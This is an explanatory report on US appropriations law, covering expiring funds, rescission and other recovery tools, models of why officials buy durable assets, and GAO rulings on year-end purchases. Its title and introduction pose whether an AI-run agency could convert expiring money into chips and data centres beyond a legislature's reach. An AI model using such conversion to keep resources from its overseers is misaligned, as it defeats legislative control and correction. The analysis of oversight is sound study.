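# How government agencies turn expiring funds into lasting assets, and whether an AI-run agency could do so beyond a legislature's reach

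## How public money expires and how a legislature can take it back

Legislatures control public agencies partly by putting time limits on their funding. In the United States, Congress funds agencies by passing appropriations, laws that permit an agency to commit public money to a stated purpose, usually within a stated period. When the period ends, the permission lapses and the agency has to ask for a new appropriation, which gives Congress a regular occasion to review the agency's work.

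Spare parts, a long lease or an endowed foundation can stay useful for years after an agency's permission to spend the money has ended. Conversion here means using expiring or expired money to obtain something that remains useful or available afterwards. US officials have worried about it since at least 1901, when the Comptroller of the Treasury warned against buying articles only to use up an appropriation. The same worry now applies to a public agency in which AI systems make most spending and operating decisions, where the lasting assets might be specialised chips, data and data centres. Whether a legislature could still reach those assets depends on rules that lawyers and auditors developed for purchases such as pencils, aircraft and land.

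### The life of an annual appropriation

An appropriation is permission to spend, and no cash is set aside for it. The Treasury pays the government's bills as they fall due, using taxes and borrowing, so when money "returns to the Treasury", only the accounts change. *Availability of Appropriations* makes this point in a footnote. It is the chapter on time limits in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), which US budget lawyers call the Red Book. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, publishes the book and still lists the chapter, read with its annual update, as current.

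The permission lets an agency obligate money, which means making a legally binding commitment to pay, such as by signing a contract or awarding a grant, and then pay it. The payment can come years after the obligation. In 1977, for example, the Interior Department wanted to buy land, take title immediately and pay the seller over as much as four years, because a lump sum would have raised the seller's tax bill and therefore the price. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, did not object, provided that the department needed the land in the year it exercised its option to buy and obligated the full price against that year's money.

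An agency may make new commitments from an annual appropriation until it expires on 30 September, the last day of the US fiscal year. For the next five fiscal years, the agency may use the expired account only to record commitments it had already made, correct their amounts and pay them. Then, under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the account closes and any remaining balance is cancelled, including money the agency had committed but not yet paid. If a valid bill arrives later, the agency pays it from its current appropriation for the same purpose, but it may use no more than 1 percent of that appropriation for all such bills combined.

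Congress set the five-year limit only in 1990. Before that, obligated balances passed after two years into merged "M" accounts, which were not tied to a fiscal year and never closed. Unobligated balances went into separate accounts, which agencies could draw on when old contracts cost more than expected. In 1989 the Air Force proposed spending over $1 billion of expired money on changes to its B-1B bomber contracts, which the law then allowed. The Defense Department's inspector general later audited the department's M accounts, which reportedly held $18.8 billion in November 1990. In a sample of obligations worth $5.2 billion, $2.3 billion proved invalid, according to GAO (1992). The inspector general projected $8 billion of invalid obligations across the balances under review, but the department apparently accepted only the amount found in the sample. Even that amount matters for recovery,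 because Congress normally cancels only unobligated money, and an invalid obligation left on the books hides money Congress could otherwise take back.

Appropriations are annual unless the law expressly provides otherwise. Multi-year money also expires, but later. Most defence research money lasts two years, most defence procurement money three, and military construction money typically five. No-year money, which Congress grants "to remain available until expended", has no expiry date. Such an account closes only if the agency head or the President finds its purpose fulfilled and the agency has paid nothing from it for two consecutive fiscal years. GAO has argued since 1978 that Congress should not grant no-year money without compelling reasons, because Congress then loses control over the size of a programme from year to year.

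The bona fide needs rule also limits what an agency can do as the expiry date approaches. Time-limited money can pay only for genuine needs of the period for which Congress gave it, with exceptions such as ordinary inventories and goods that take a long time to make. The rule does not apply to no-year money, which has no such period.

### Twelve million dollars on 20 September

For example, an agency with an annual appropriation of $100 million for fiscal year 2026 might have obligated $88 million by 20 September, with ten days left in the fiscal year. The other $12 million would be its unobligated balance.

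If the agency does nothing, the $12 million expires on 30 September but remains available to cover cost increases in the year's other commitments. If a contract within the $88 million costs $3 million more than the agency recorded, the agency can take the difference from the expired balance. It loses the remaining $9 million when the account closes on 30 September 2031.

The agency might instead buy spare parts, taking delivery and paying before the month ends. If the parts meet a genuine need of 2026, the purchase is proper. GAO's reference work states that a late date does not by itself prove that a purchase is improper. The parts then sit on a shelf with no expiry date.

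Suppose the agency instead signs a contract on 28 September for equipment that will take three years to build. If the contract satisfies the bona fide needs rule, it obligates the whole $12 million, and the agency can pay the builder from the 2026 account until September 2031. If a final bill for $2 million arrives in 2032, the agency can charge at most $1 million of it to a current appropriation of $100 million.

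Hiring preserves very little of the money. If 100 people start on 21 September at $120,000 a year, their pay for the ten days through 30 September comes to about $330,000. The agency cannot use the rest for their October salaries, as an Attorney General's opinion settled in 1886. Nearly all of the $12 million still expires, and the next budget has to cover the new employees' pay.

Moving the $12 million to a no-year fund would remove its expiry date, so an agency cannot do it on its own. Title 31 prohibits transfers of appropriations to a working fund unless a statute authorises them. Even money lawfully advanced to such a fund keeps some of its old limits. Several agencies once paid the Library of Congress more than its services cost. GAO decided in 2001 that the library could not spend the surplus on orders placed after the agencies' own money had expired, even though the fund that held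 the surplus had no expiry date.

Last, the agency might give the money to an outside body. The Small Business Administration signed awards to its Small Business Development Centers on the last day of a fiscal year, though all the centres' work would fall in the next one. GAO found no violation in 1988, because the agency's need was to assist the centres, which it could do on any day of the year, including the last. If the agency in the example has authority to make such an award and pay it at once, the $12 million moves from the government's accounts to the recipient's bank account before October.

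### Five means of recovery

Recovery covers any act by which a legislature or government takes back money or assets, or stops their use. Five means matter here.

A rescission is a law that cancels money already appropriated, normally only the unobligated part. Congress can rescind time-limited money until the account closes, so in the example it could cancel the expired $12 million in 2029. A court order does not prevent a rescission. In a 1992 case, a judge had issued a temporary restraining order requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set funds aside during a lawsuit, and Congress rescinded them. The appeals court held that no court could then award the funds, because such an order does not bind Congress.

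Deobligation cancels or reduces a recorded obligation and frees the money behind it. Agencies deobligate when they end a project or correct an estimate, and Congress can require it by law, as it did in 1990 for money that had been in M accounts for more than five years. If the obligation is a contract, the government can use termination for convenience, which is its right to end a contract by paying the contractor's allowable costs, even if the contractor is not at fault. If the agency in the example terminates its equipment contract in 2028 after paying $7 million, and owes another $1 million in costs, that frees $4 million. Because the 2026 money has expired, the agency can use the $4 million only to adjust other obligations from 2026. In 1983, GAO applied this rule to the Army, which could not buy more thermal viewers with the money it saved after a contractor delivered them for less than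 the agreed price. If the agency had funded the contract with no-year money, it could spend the $4 million on new obligations, and Congress would have to rescind the money to take it back.

Congress can also deal directly with assets the government has already paid for, by passing a law that orders whoever holds them to sell them or transfer them to another body.

A ban on use, written into a spending law, forbids an agency to spend money on a stated activity. RedState's *USDA Overhaul Put on Hold As Judge Sides With Congress* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California temporarily halted a reorganisation of the Department of Agriculture on 13 October 2026 because it likely violated such a ban. The restrictions were due to expire on 11 December. Another weakness of bans is that their reach depends heavily on their wording. In 1951 GAO concluded that a yearly ceiling on certain staff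 costs of a planning commission also stopped the commission from using its older no-year balances for those costs. In 1983 it concluded that a ban on paying certain participants in nuclear licensing cases left older money usable, because Congress had confined the ban to "proceedings funded in this Act".

The fifth means is to refuse to fund running costs. Many assets are of little use without yearly money for storage, power, repairs and staff. That money stops if Congress does not provide it, so no new law is needed, whereas a rescission, an order to sell or a ban has to pass both chambers and get past the President's veto.

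The reach of each means depends mostly on how far the $12 million has travelled.

| What the agency did with the $12 million | Means that still reach it | Means that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Let it expire | Rescission, until the account closes in 2031 | Termination and orders to sell, since the agency has bought nothing |
| Bought stock and paid | Order to sell or transfer; a ban on spending money to issue or use the stock | Rescission and deobligation; refusal of running costs, if storage is cheap |
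| Signed a three-year contract | Termination, less the contractor's costs; a ban worded to cover 2026 money | Ordinary rescission, while the money stays obligated; refusal of next year's money, since the agency has already set the price aside |
| Hired staff | Refusal of next year's salaries; a ban on paying for the posts; rescission of the unspent part | Orders to sell |
| Moved it lawfully to a no-year fund | Rescission of whatever is unobligated; a ban worded to cover earlier money | Refusal of running costs, for as long as the fund can pay them itself |
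| Paid cash to an outside body | Repayment terms in the award; an order to transfer, if the law binds that body; refusal of further grants, if it needs them | Rescission and deobligation; a ban that covers only the agency's own spending |

Of the differences shown in the table, payment most affects whether Congress can take money back. Once an agency pays an obligation, the authority behind it "ceases to exist for the purpose of obligation", in GAO's words, and Congress has nothing left to rescind. Cash held by an outside body is the hardest to recover because the agency has already paid it out and the spending laws may not bind the holder. Staff are the easiest for Congress to cut, since they need new money every year.

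### Outlasting a date, a legislature or a president

A legislature may still control an asset that outlasts the funds that paid for it. The equipment contract in the example runs three years past the end of fiscal 2026, but Congress can order it terminated at any time if it is willing to pay the costs.

It is harder for an agency to keep money against a later legislature's wishes, but a 1961 ruling shows when it can. Congress had given the Federal Aviation Administration no-year money to buy aircraft, then explicitly refused a request the next year for more money for the same purpose. The Comptroller General held that the agency could go on spending the old balance, because a later act changes earlier money only where it does so expressly or by clear implication. Congress could have rescinded the balance but had not. Such a balance therefore remains available when a legislature disapproves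 of its use but cannot, or does not, pass a law to stop it.

The elected executive can also keep money from an agency, and can use an expiry date against the legislature that set it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may propose a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers it. If Congress does not agree, the president must let the agency spend the money. In 2025 Congress agreed to about $9 billion of cuts that the administration had requested in June. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) recounts that President Trump proposed to cancel $810 million on 25 September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left and the House away until November. The money expired on 30 September without a vote.

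Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission and disagree about whether it is legal. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the President may not withhold money past its expiry unless Congress rescinds it, because the act requires the administration to make the money available and an agency cannot obligate expired money. The White House budget office notes that the act does not expressly forbid a proposal late in the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. The act's wording favors GAO's reading, but the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion pocket rescission of foreign aid go ahead in 2025 without deciding whether the practice is lawful, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). A federal appeals court held in 1977 that judges may keep money available past its expiry date only if someone sued before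 that date.

Permanent funding does not stop the executive from trying to leave an agency without money either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve and needs no annual appropriation, but its acting director, Russell Vought, a presidential appointee who also heads the White House budget office, declined to request any. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued him over the refusal. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reported that a federal court in Oregon held it unlawful on 25 September 2026, becoming the third district court to reject the government's reading of the funding statute.

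Agencies usually convert expiring funds with the legislature's permission. Congress writes the words that make money no-year. In the 1990s it passed laws that let agencies use one year's money to buy goods and services across several fiscal years. For 2001 it kept two-year aid for Eastern Europe and the Baltic states available until spent, as long as the agency had obligated it in time. An auditor who finds an asset that has outlasted its appropriation therefore still has to check whether Congress allowed it.

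## Economic models of why officials choose assets that last

Congress often lets agencies buy things that outlast their funding. Officials might want such assets because the money will otherwise lapse, or because they fear that whoever controls next year's budget will refuse to pay for the same work. Most formal models deal with the second motive, but they usually describe voters or elected governments, so they need some adjustment to fit an agency.

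### Services or equipment

Suppose an agency has $10 million to spend this year. It can buy services, which it values at 10 and uses up within the year, or equipment, which is worth 4 this year and 4m next year, where m measures how much the agency will need extra capability then. If Congress renews the budget, m is 0.5, because new money can pay for the same work and the old equipment adds little. If Congress does not renew it, m is 2, because the equipment is all the agency has left.

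With p as the probability of renewal, the equipment's expected worth is

4 + 4 × [0.5p + 2(1 − p)] = 12 − 6p.

The agency prefers equipment to services when it values the equipment at more than 10, which happens when p, the chance of renewal, is below one third. An agency certain of renewal values the equipment at 6 and buys services, while an agency with a one-in-five chance of renewal values it at 10.8 and buys it.

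The economist Amihai Glazer argued in *Politics and the Choice of Durability* (1989) that voters or legislators who fear losing power may prefer durable, capital-intensive projects to smaller and more efficient ones, because durable projects limit what later governments can do. This account follows the summary in *Legislative Turnover, Fiscal Policy, and Economic Growth* (Uppal and Glazer, 2011). The argument assumes that today's majority can build a bridge that will still stand when it loses power, but cannot make a later majority keep paying for a service.

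Glazer (2021) noted in a lecture, *Commitment Problems in Government*, that the bias towards durability also appears when an incumbent opposes a policy that future politicians will favour. For example, if later majorities will replace a cheap bridge every ten years and tax everyone for it, a voter who never wanted a bridge may still prefer to pay once for one that lasts.

### Leaving a successor with debts

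A majority can also bind its successors by borrowing. *Voting on the Budget Deficit* (Tabellini and Alesina, 1988; final version 1990) models a group that votes in each of two periods on spending for two public goods, such as defence and welfare. The group receives one unit of output per period, can borrow at zero interest and must repay everything by the end of the second period. People differ only in how much weight they give each good, so the median voter decides. In the first period, the median voter chooses the current mix of goods and how much to borrow, without being able to foresee the tastes of the next median voter. In the second period, that voter divides what is left after repayment.

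A median voter who is sure to decide again borrows nothing, because even spending over the two periods suits him best. If someone else may decide, borrowing costs him less, since some of the future spending he gives up would have gone to things he does not value. Take a majority that cares only about defence, and let π be the chance that the next majority does too. Otherwise the next majority will buy only welfare. If the benefit of spending rises with its square root, today's majority chooses its borrowing b to maximise

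√(1 + b) + π√(1 − b),

which gives b = (1 − π²)/(1 + π²). With an even chance of agreement it borrows 0.6, so it spends 1.6 now and leaves 0.4. If the chance falls to one in four, it borrows about 0.88.

Tabellini and Alesina prove the general version of this case. If the next majority will buy only one of the goods and may disagree with the present majority, the present majority borrows, and it borrows more the further apart it expects their tastes to be. If the next majority will buy some of each good, whether the present majority borrows depends on the shape of people's preferences. Debt shrinks the next budget, and under many standard assumptions a smaller budget brings the next majority's mix closer to the one the present majority wants. But if the present majority expects to dislike the next mix, it may also want to save, to soften the loss. The first effect is stronger for a large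 class of commonly used utility functions, so the present majority borrows, while for others it runs a surplus.

The model also depends on successors repaying the debt, although nothing binds them to any particular spending. Tabellini and Alesina acknowledge this asymmetry and suggest that the people who hold a government's debt would fight a default. When an agency signs a long contract, the contractor becomes a similar creditor. Equipment the agency already owns creates no such creditor, so a successor can leave it idle without owing anyone anything.

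A rule against deficits does not easily solve the problem. In the model, everyone would vote for a balanced-budget rule before knowing who will hold the majority. But once in power, a majority wants the rule to bind its successors but not itself, and it can repeal the rule by a simple majority vote. Requiring a larger majority for repeal would make the rule last, but it would also slow the response to emergencies. A congressional rule against buying lasting assets at year-end would have the same weakness if the majority that wanted a purchase could vote itself an exception.

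Successive governments may also disagree about how much to spend in total. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that knows its successor will want more public consumption. Consumption ends up between the levels each government would choose if it held power throughout. If the conservative government is stubborn enough, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. Being stubborn roughly means caring more about reaching its preferred level of spending than about the harm from taxes that are too low now and too high later. A government that wants more spending than its successor does the reverse, and pays down debt so that its successor has more room to spend.

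Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested this on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections from 1976 to 1994. He estimated that right-wing governments certain of defeat accumulated 15 percent more debt than if they had been certain of staying in office, while left-wing governments certain of defeat cut theirs by 11 percent. These results fit Persson and Svensson's model better than Alesina and Tabellini's related model, in which both kinds of government borrow more when they expect to lose. Pettersson Lidbom could not observe what governments expected, so he inferred it from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. His estimates therefore assume that lasting local differences affected debt only through the risk of defeat, which his statistical test did not reject.

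The left-wing governments are the closer parallel to an agency that wants its work to continue. A Swedish municipality could provide for later spending by repaying debt now, but a US agency with one-year money cannot save it for new commitments next year. To provide for later years, the agency has to hold goods, contracts or claims on other bodies, so the expiry date makes lasting purchases more attractive.

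### Shielding a programme from its opponents

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe applied similar reasoning to the design of agencies. He argued that groups which win power try to protect their programmes from the groups that will replace them. The winners write rigid mandates into law, staff the agency with professionals who guard their own autonomy, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role. These measures make the agency less effective and harder for its own creators to direct. Moe thought the protection was worth these drawbacks in the United States because so many people can block new legislation that a protective law is hard to repeal. In a parliamentary system the next majority could simply repeal it.

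de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objected that the risk of losing power and the cost of protection both vary, and that Moe had treated them as fixed. Moe's main examples were environmentalists and consumer groups, which had rarely held power and could not expect to keep it. De Figueiredo asked what their stronger opponents would do.

His model is a repeated game between two interest groups. In each period, the first group holds power with probability γ and the second with probability 1 − γ. The group in power carries out its own programme and decides whether to cancel its rival's. A group receives 1 when only its own programme stands, 0 when only its rival's does, and an amount between 0 and 1 when both do. If neither group can protect its programme, they can sustain a truce as long as the value of coexistence is high enough. A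 truce is easiest to sustain when the groups are equally likely to hold power, because a group almost certain to stay in power has little reason to fear retaliation. The journal version, de Figueiredo (2002), links this result to political systems in which few people can block a law.

He then let each group insulate its programme the first time it takes power. Insulation makes the programme permanent but reduces its worth to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be. Suppose each period counts for nine tenths of the one before, coexistence is worth 0.6, the groups cancel whatever they can, and the rival does not insulate. Suppose also that the group now in power has probability γ of holding power in each later period. Insulating is then worth α × [1 + 9(γ + 0.6(1 − γ))] to that group, and leaving the programme exposed is worth 1 + 9γ. If γ is one in ten, the group gains from insulating even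 if doing so destroys 70 percent of the programme's worth, but if γ is nine in ten, it gains only if the loss stays below about 6 percent.

De Figueiredo's general results follow this pattern. Both groups use insulation when its drawbacks are small, neither does when they are very large, and only the weaker group does in between. As the groups' chances of holding power become more equal, the range in which only the weaker group uses insulation shrinks. Moe was therefore right that uncertainty can lead to insulation, but a long-excluded group with a brief hold on power has the strongest reason to accept its drawbacks.

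This suggests that agency officials should be most inclined to buy lasting assets as protection when their funding is generous but they expect it to end soon. An agency with dependable appropriations has less to gain from giving up current services for equipment.

### The last week of the year

Fear of a successor could lead an agency to buy equipment in any month, so it does not explain a rush in September. Theories of bureau behaviour come closer to explaining it. William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that agencies try to maximise their budgets and know more than legislators about their own costs. According to de Figueiredo's summary, they can use that advantage to obtain appropriations far above what the legislature would ideally give. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed in 1974 that officials care about discretionary surplus, the part of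 a budget that exceeds the minimum cost of the work. Officials cannot legally pocket the surplus, but they can spend it on things they like, such as extra staff or better equipment.

Critics of Niskanen replied that rare hearings and punishments do not show a lack of control, since legislators can set an agency's procedures in advance and step in only when someone complains. Still, in both Niskanen's model and Migué and Bélanger's, an unspent balance is awkward for an agency because legislators can take it as a sign that the agency could have managed on less. This gives the agency a reason to spend the money before it expires, but no reason to choose a lasting asset such as a crane over a conference.

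Expiry tilts the choice towards durable assets. If the agency with $10 million has reached the last week of the fiscal year, services bought now are worth only 3, because little time remains to use them. Equipment is still worth 12 − 6p, which is never less than 6, so equipment is the better choice at any p. Even an agency that is certain of renewal and has the legislature's full support would choose equipment.

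The fall from 10 to 3 is a made-up figure, and only procurement data can show how far the quality of purchases falls at year-end. The example also assumes that equipment bought in the last week still delivers its full worth of 4 this year. If it arrives too late to deliver any of that, its total worth is 8 − 6p, and it beats services only when p is below five sixths. That limit is still much higher than the one third that applied earlier in the year.

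If the agency could carry the money over, it would no longer have this first motive, because it could wait and buy useful services in October. The second motive could remain, because an agency that fears a rescission would still have a reason to turn its balance into something else.

### Equipment that needs next year's budget

So far the equipment has worked whether or not Congress renewed the budget. Suppose instead that it needs operators, power and repairs that only next year's appropriation can pay for. Then m is still 0.5 if the budget is renewed but 0 if it is not, which makes its expected value 0.5p. The equipment is now worth

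4 + 4 × 0.5p = 4 + 2p,

or at most 6. With services again worth 10, equipment never wins. Fear of losing the budget now counts against it, because an agency that expects no money next year would be buying something it could not run.

Most assets fall between these cases. Let k be the share of the equipment's worth that survives without a renewed budget. Its total worth is then 4 + 2p + 8k(1 − p). An agency certain to lose its budget prefers the equipment to services only if k is above three quarters. If the chance of renewal is one in five, k must exceed seven eighths, and if it is one third or more, no value of k is enough. In this example, then, even a modest dependence on yearly money outweighs the second motive.

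An agency that wants to keep a capability against a successor's wishes therefore has to secure the running costs as well as the asset. It might choose goods that need little upkeep, pay for maintenance in advance or find income from outside the budget. Computing hardware is harder to protect this way the more power and staff it needs each year.

Running costs weaken the first motive less. In the last week of the year, dependent equipment, at 4 + 2p, is still worth more than services, at 3. Late delivery can reverse this, especially if renewal is unlikely. An agency certain to lose its budget prefers the services once delay removes more than a quarter of this year's use of the equipment. For an agency certain of renewal, the threshold is three quarters. An agency might therefore buy machines in September that it cannot keep running unless Congress funds it again. The purchase makes sense as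 a response to expiry, but it gives the agency almost no independence.

### Whether the public would choose the same

Officials may buy lasting things simply because the public is better off with them. A bridge serves people who cannot yet vote, and a programme that stops during a budget deadlock may cost a great deal to restart. In the example, how strong this objection is depends on why the budget was not renewed. If Congress wanted to renew it but could not agree on a bill in time, its members would presumably share the agency's view that the equipment is valuable next year, and the purchase insures against deadlock. If Congress ended the programme because it no longer wanted the work, the equipment is worth nothing to Congress in that year, and the purchase works around its decision. In that second case, at a one-in-five chance of renewal, the agency values the equipment at 10.8 and Congress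 values it at 4.4, compared with 10 for services.

An expired balance is also worth less to the agency than to the public. The agency gains little or nothing from money it lets lapse, so it prefers equipment worth 6 to services worth 3. But when the money lapses, the government as a whole can borrow $10 million less. If that saving is worth 10, an agency sure of renewal leaves the public worse off by 4 when it buys the equipment, even though that was the best purchase available.

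A rule against such purchases may not be an improvement. *Public Investment as Commitment*, a working paper on infrastructure, education and the environment, also argues that long-lived public assets commit later decision-makers to current preferences, which biases investment. But in its model, a strict cost-benefit rule that removes these biases lowers welfare when decision-makers' preferences are inconsistent over time. The result concerns large investments across a whole economy, so it offers limited support for an agency's September purchases.

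If officials bought lasting assets only for the public's benefit, these purchases should not depend on whether they expect to stay in office. Uppal and Glazer tested a similar prediction in the fifty US states from 1980 to 2007. They used term limits and redistricting as sources of legislative turnover, reasoning that neither should affect spending directly. In his lecture, Glazer said that a 25-point rise in turnover, typical of states with term limits, increases capital spending by 0.2 percent of state income, compared with average capital spending of about 1 percent. The published version, Uppal and Glazer (2015), concludes that the extra spending "may be designed to constrain future governments".

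That caution is warranted, because visible projects can also win votes. Uppal and Glazer cite a study of Colombian municipalities in which investment rose in election years while some current spending fell. Results for other places and offices are mixed. In Indian states, Uppal found that high turnover raised public consumption at the expense of investment. Glazer's lecture also cites a 1995 study by Crain and Oakley, in which US states with more volatile electorates had about $113 more public capital per person, which fits the durability argument. But states that let governors serve unlimited terms spent about $40 more per person on public capital, which is harder to reconcile with that argument.

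Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, studied states that lengthened governors' terms from two years to four between 1937 and 2008. Longer terms reduced state spending by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly through lower current spending. The extra spending under short terms therefore went largely to things that did not last. In theory, durability can also discourage investment. In Callander and Raiha's (2017) model of repeated elections, where policies outlast a single term, governments invest too little and deliberately waste money on projects they never carry out.

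There is fairly good evidence that insecurity affects public spending, but only weak evidence that it favours lasting assets. All of this evidence concerns elected politicians, who, unlike career officials, can gain votes by building a road. A study of agencies could separate the effect of expiry dates from that of uncertain renewal by comparing offices that do similar work but differ in each. It would also have to record which of their purchases could keep running without new money.

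## Legal rulings on stockpiles and prepayments

An agency can use expiring money to buy something lasting in September only if the purchase satisfies the bona fide needs rule. In 1901 the Comptroller of the Treasury called buying merely to use up an appropriation "a plain violation of the law". But in the same ruling he defended late purchases that met a genuine need, because banning them would punish officials who had saved money for emergencies. *The Bona Fide Needs Rule*, a Red Book chapter reprinted by the contracting website Wifcon, still quotes the ruling. In 2013 GAO repeated that wanting to use up the remaining dollars is not itself a need.

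Officials rarely write that motive on a purchase order, so GAO judges the need from the order, the dates, the kind of goods and the quantity.

### Four tests for a late purchase

An auditor first checks whether the agency placed a binding order for specific goods before the money expired. GAO's *Architect of the Capitol* (2026) recounts that Congress made this a legal requirement because some agencies had defined "obligation" loosely to shrink the balance they would otherwise lose. In September 2004, for example, the Defense Department ordered "equipment through the Pentagon IT Store". GAO found that this order committed nothing until the department e-mailed a list of items in the next fiscal year. Another order, for "XEROX 3400 Printers", was specific enough to count as an obligation from the day the department submitted it.

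An agency normally charges the cost of a valid order to the year in which it will use the goods. In 1921 the Comptroller General rejected an order for gasoline that an agency had placed three days before the fiscal year ended, with monthly deliveries to follow in the new year. He accepted that an office might need a typewriter during the year but not buy it until late June. But he held that gasoline could not meet a need of the old year if the contract ruled out delivery before the new one.

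Two exceptions cover goods the agency will use later. Under the lead-time exception, it may order early if the supplier needs time to make or deliver the goods, as long as the wait is necessary and the goods are not readily available from other sellers. The stock-level exception covers standard items in common use. An agency may replace stock it used this year, even if it will not issue the replacements until next year, and may add stock for "expanded office needs".

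Last, the quantity and delivery time have to be reasonable, which GAO decides case by case. In 1957 it questioned the Department of Veterans Affairs' purchase of a chemical that would sit in stock for more than a year and might deteriorate before it was used. Wifcon's *Delivery of Materials Beyond the Fiscal Year*, also a reprint from the Red Book, cites that case as a limit on replacing stock.

GAO applies these tests as of the day the agency incurs the obligation. An agency that had a genuine need when it ordered has not broken the rule if the goods later go unused, so the records it made before ordering are important evidence of whether it had that need.

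### Emergency supplies for the Capitol

On 27 September 2023, three days before its annual appropriation expired, the Architect of the Capitol committed $4,560,500 to emergency supplies. The Architect's office maintains the Capitol and its grounds and stores emergency goods for the House, the Senate, the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress. Staff requested the supplies almost two months after the office's 28 July deadline for purchase requests and obtained an override. The goods arrived between 10 October 2023 and 25 January 2024, after the fiscal year that funded them had ended. By August 2024 the office had issued about 7 percent of the items.

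| Item | Bought | Issued by August 2024 | Share issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tests | 115,000 | 30,780 | 27% |
| KN-95 masks | 100,000 | 720 | 0.7% |
| N95 masks | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Boxes of gloves | 100,000 | 580 | 0.6% |
| Containers of disinfectant wipes | 100,000 | 3,800 | 3.8% |

The office's inspector general, who had received a complaint about the order, questioned the use of 2023 money for goods that would all arrive in fiscal 2024, in quantities he considered unreasonable. He did not object to buying tests and protective equipment as such, but he thought staff were unlikely to use these goods that year, or before they expired. He said the tests expired in August 2024, when about 84,000 were still in stock. The Architect's office said the tests had a shelf life of 12 months and the wipes 24 months, while the masks and gloves had no set shelf life.

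GAO upheld the purchase on 8 April 2026, although the order was barely specific enough. The contract change mentioned only "materials/supplies", which GAO considered too vague by itself. But an internal form listed each item with its quantity and price, and the inspector general had found that the office ordered those items on the day it signed. GAO accepted this evidence and told the office to keep proper records of what it asks contractors to supply.

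The lead-time exception did not apply because the office mentioned past shortages but did not identify any lead time its supplier required, so the purchase depended on the stock-level exception. The office explained that it had allowed four tests for each of about 30,000 legislative staff, that infections had risen in July 2023 and that the agencies it served were asking for more equipment. It had also distributed 592,422 tests and 547,560 masks in fiscal 2022, which suggested that it could use the new stock within a year. GAO found both the quantity and the delivery time reasonable.

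These grounds are stronger for the tests and masks than for the gloves and wipes. In fiscal 2022, which ended a year before the order, the office distributed fewer gloves and wipes than it bought in this order. The order also came to more than three boxes of gloves per person. On this point, GAO noted only that the office had reported shortages in earlier years.

GAO then set aside its 1957 concern about goods that might spoil, reasoning that this purchase served an emergency plan and that the office had identified the need when it ordered. The need was real even if the emergency never came or the supplies expired first. The missed internal deadline did not matter either, because an office cannot shorten the time an appropriation is available by setting itself an earlier date.

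### How far preparedness stretches

GAO relied on two precedents that differ from the Capitol purchase in important ways. GAO's *Farmers Home Administration (FmHA) purchase of office chairs* (1994) concerned 440 chairs that an Agriculture Department agency ordered in June 1991 and received in November and December, after the fiscal year had ended. The department's lawyers thought the chairs met a need of the next fiscal year. GAO disagreed, because the agency had been trying to buy chairs since September 1990 and its office moves had been repeatedly delayed. GAO accepted that the order might have been for general stock rather than a particular room, but the agency had placed it three months before its money expired, and office chairs do not go out of date in a year.

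The other precedent is an internal memorandum, *Proposed Purchase of Protective Hoods* (Poling, 2003), in which GAO lawyer Susan Poling advised the agency's general counsel that GAO could buy hoods for use in a terrorist attack. She was dealing with a different restriction, which bars agencies from spending public money on items that mainly benefit an individual. She concluded that an agency may buy protective gear if the threat is legitimate and the gear is a reasonable response to it. The number of hoods had to reflect how many people were in the building at any one time. She did not discuss which year's money should pay for them. In 2026 GAO nevertheless cited her memorandum to support keeping stock for "legitimately anticipated dangers and exigencies", applying a standard for what an agency may buy to a dispute about when it may buy it.

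An agency can now defend a late purchase on grounds that would not have justified the 1921 gasoline purchase. Suppose an agency orders the same amount of fuel in late September for its emergency generators, takes delivery over the next four months, and can produce a plan that calls for the fuel. Under the 2026 reasoning, the order would probably stand even if the agency never ran the generators.

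There is a good argument for that result, because emergency stock is a form of insurance, and auditors who judged it by later use would fault every agency whose emergency never came. The weakness is that the agency itself assesses the danger, writes the plan and chooses the quantity, and GAO did not indicate how many gloves would have been too many. An inspector general who suspects that an office is just using up its balance has to show that its estimate was unreasonable when it was made, and unopened boxes a year later are little evidence of that.

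The stock-level exception covers only ordinary items, so an agency that wants custom equipment still has to show a real lead time. The Architect's office had also used a budget request to tell Congress about its new central depository. An agency whose plan first appeared in the last week of September would have a weaker case.

Congress can restrict late spending without proving anyone's motive. For 1990, it barred the Defense Department from obligating more than 20 percent of the year's appropriations in the last two months, slightly more than an even share. GAO has supported such caps as temporary measures but finds them hard to administer. The Red Book chapter that Wifcon reprints warns that they may only move the rush a few months earlier.

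### Paying before delivery

When an agency orders masks in September, the Treasury normally pays nothing until they arrive. Section 3324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code bars contract payments that exceed the value of the goods or services already delivered, unless an appropriation or another law authorises an advance. The ban dates from 1823 and was meant to protect the government from paying for things it might never receive, according to Federal News Network's *Blame the lawyers if your agency is paying 10%-to-25% more* (2023).

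The ban also helps a later Congress that wants to end a long contract early. Because the agency has to pay in stages, cancelling the contract can still save much of the price. If the agency had paid in full at signing, the government would have to ask the supplier for a refund.

As an exception, agencies may pay in advance for publications for their "auditory or visual use". In GAO's *National Labor Relations Board* (2007), the board argued that this exception also freed it from the bona fide needs rule. On 6 September 2006, it had used that year's money to renew its subscriptions to seven online databases for another year each. Five were due to end on 30 September and two on 31 October.

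GAO allowed the board to use 2006 money for the five renewals, even though those subscriptions ran entirely in fiscal 2007. The board's lawyers needed the databases on 1 October, and GAO did not expect the board to risk a gap by waiting until that day to order. The board could have renewed the other two subscriptions in October, however, so GAO told it to charge their combined cost of $91,910.48 to its 2007 appropriation.

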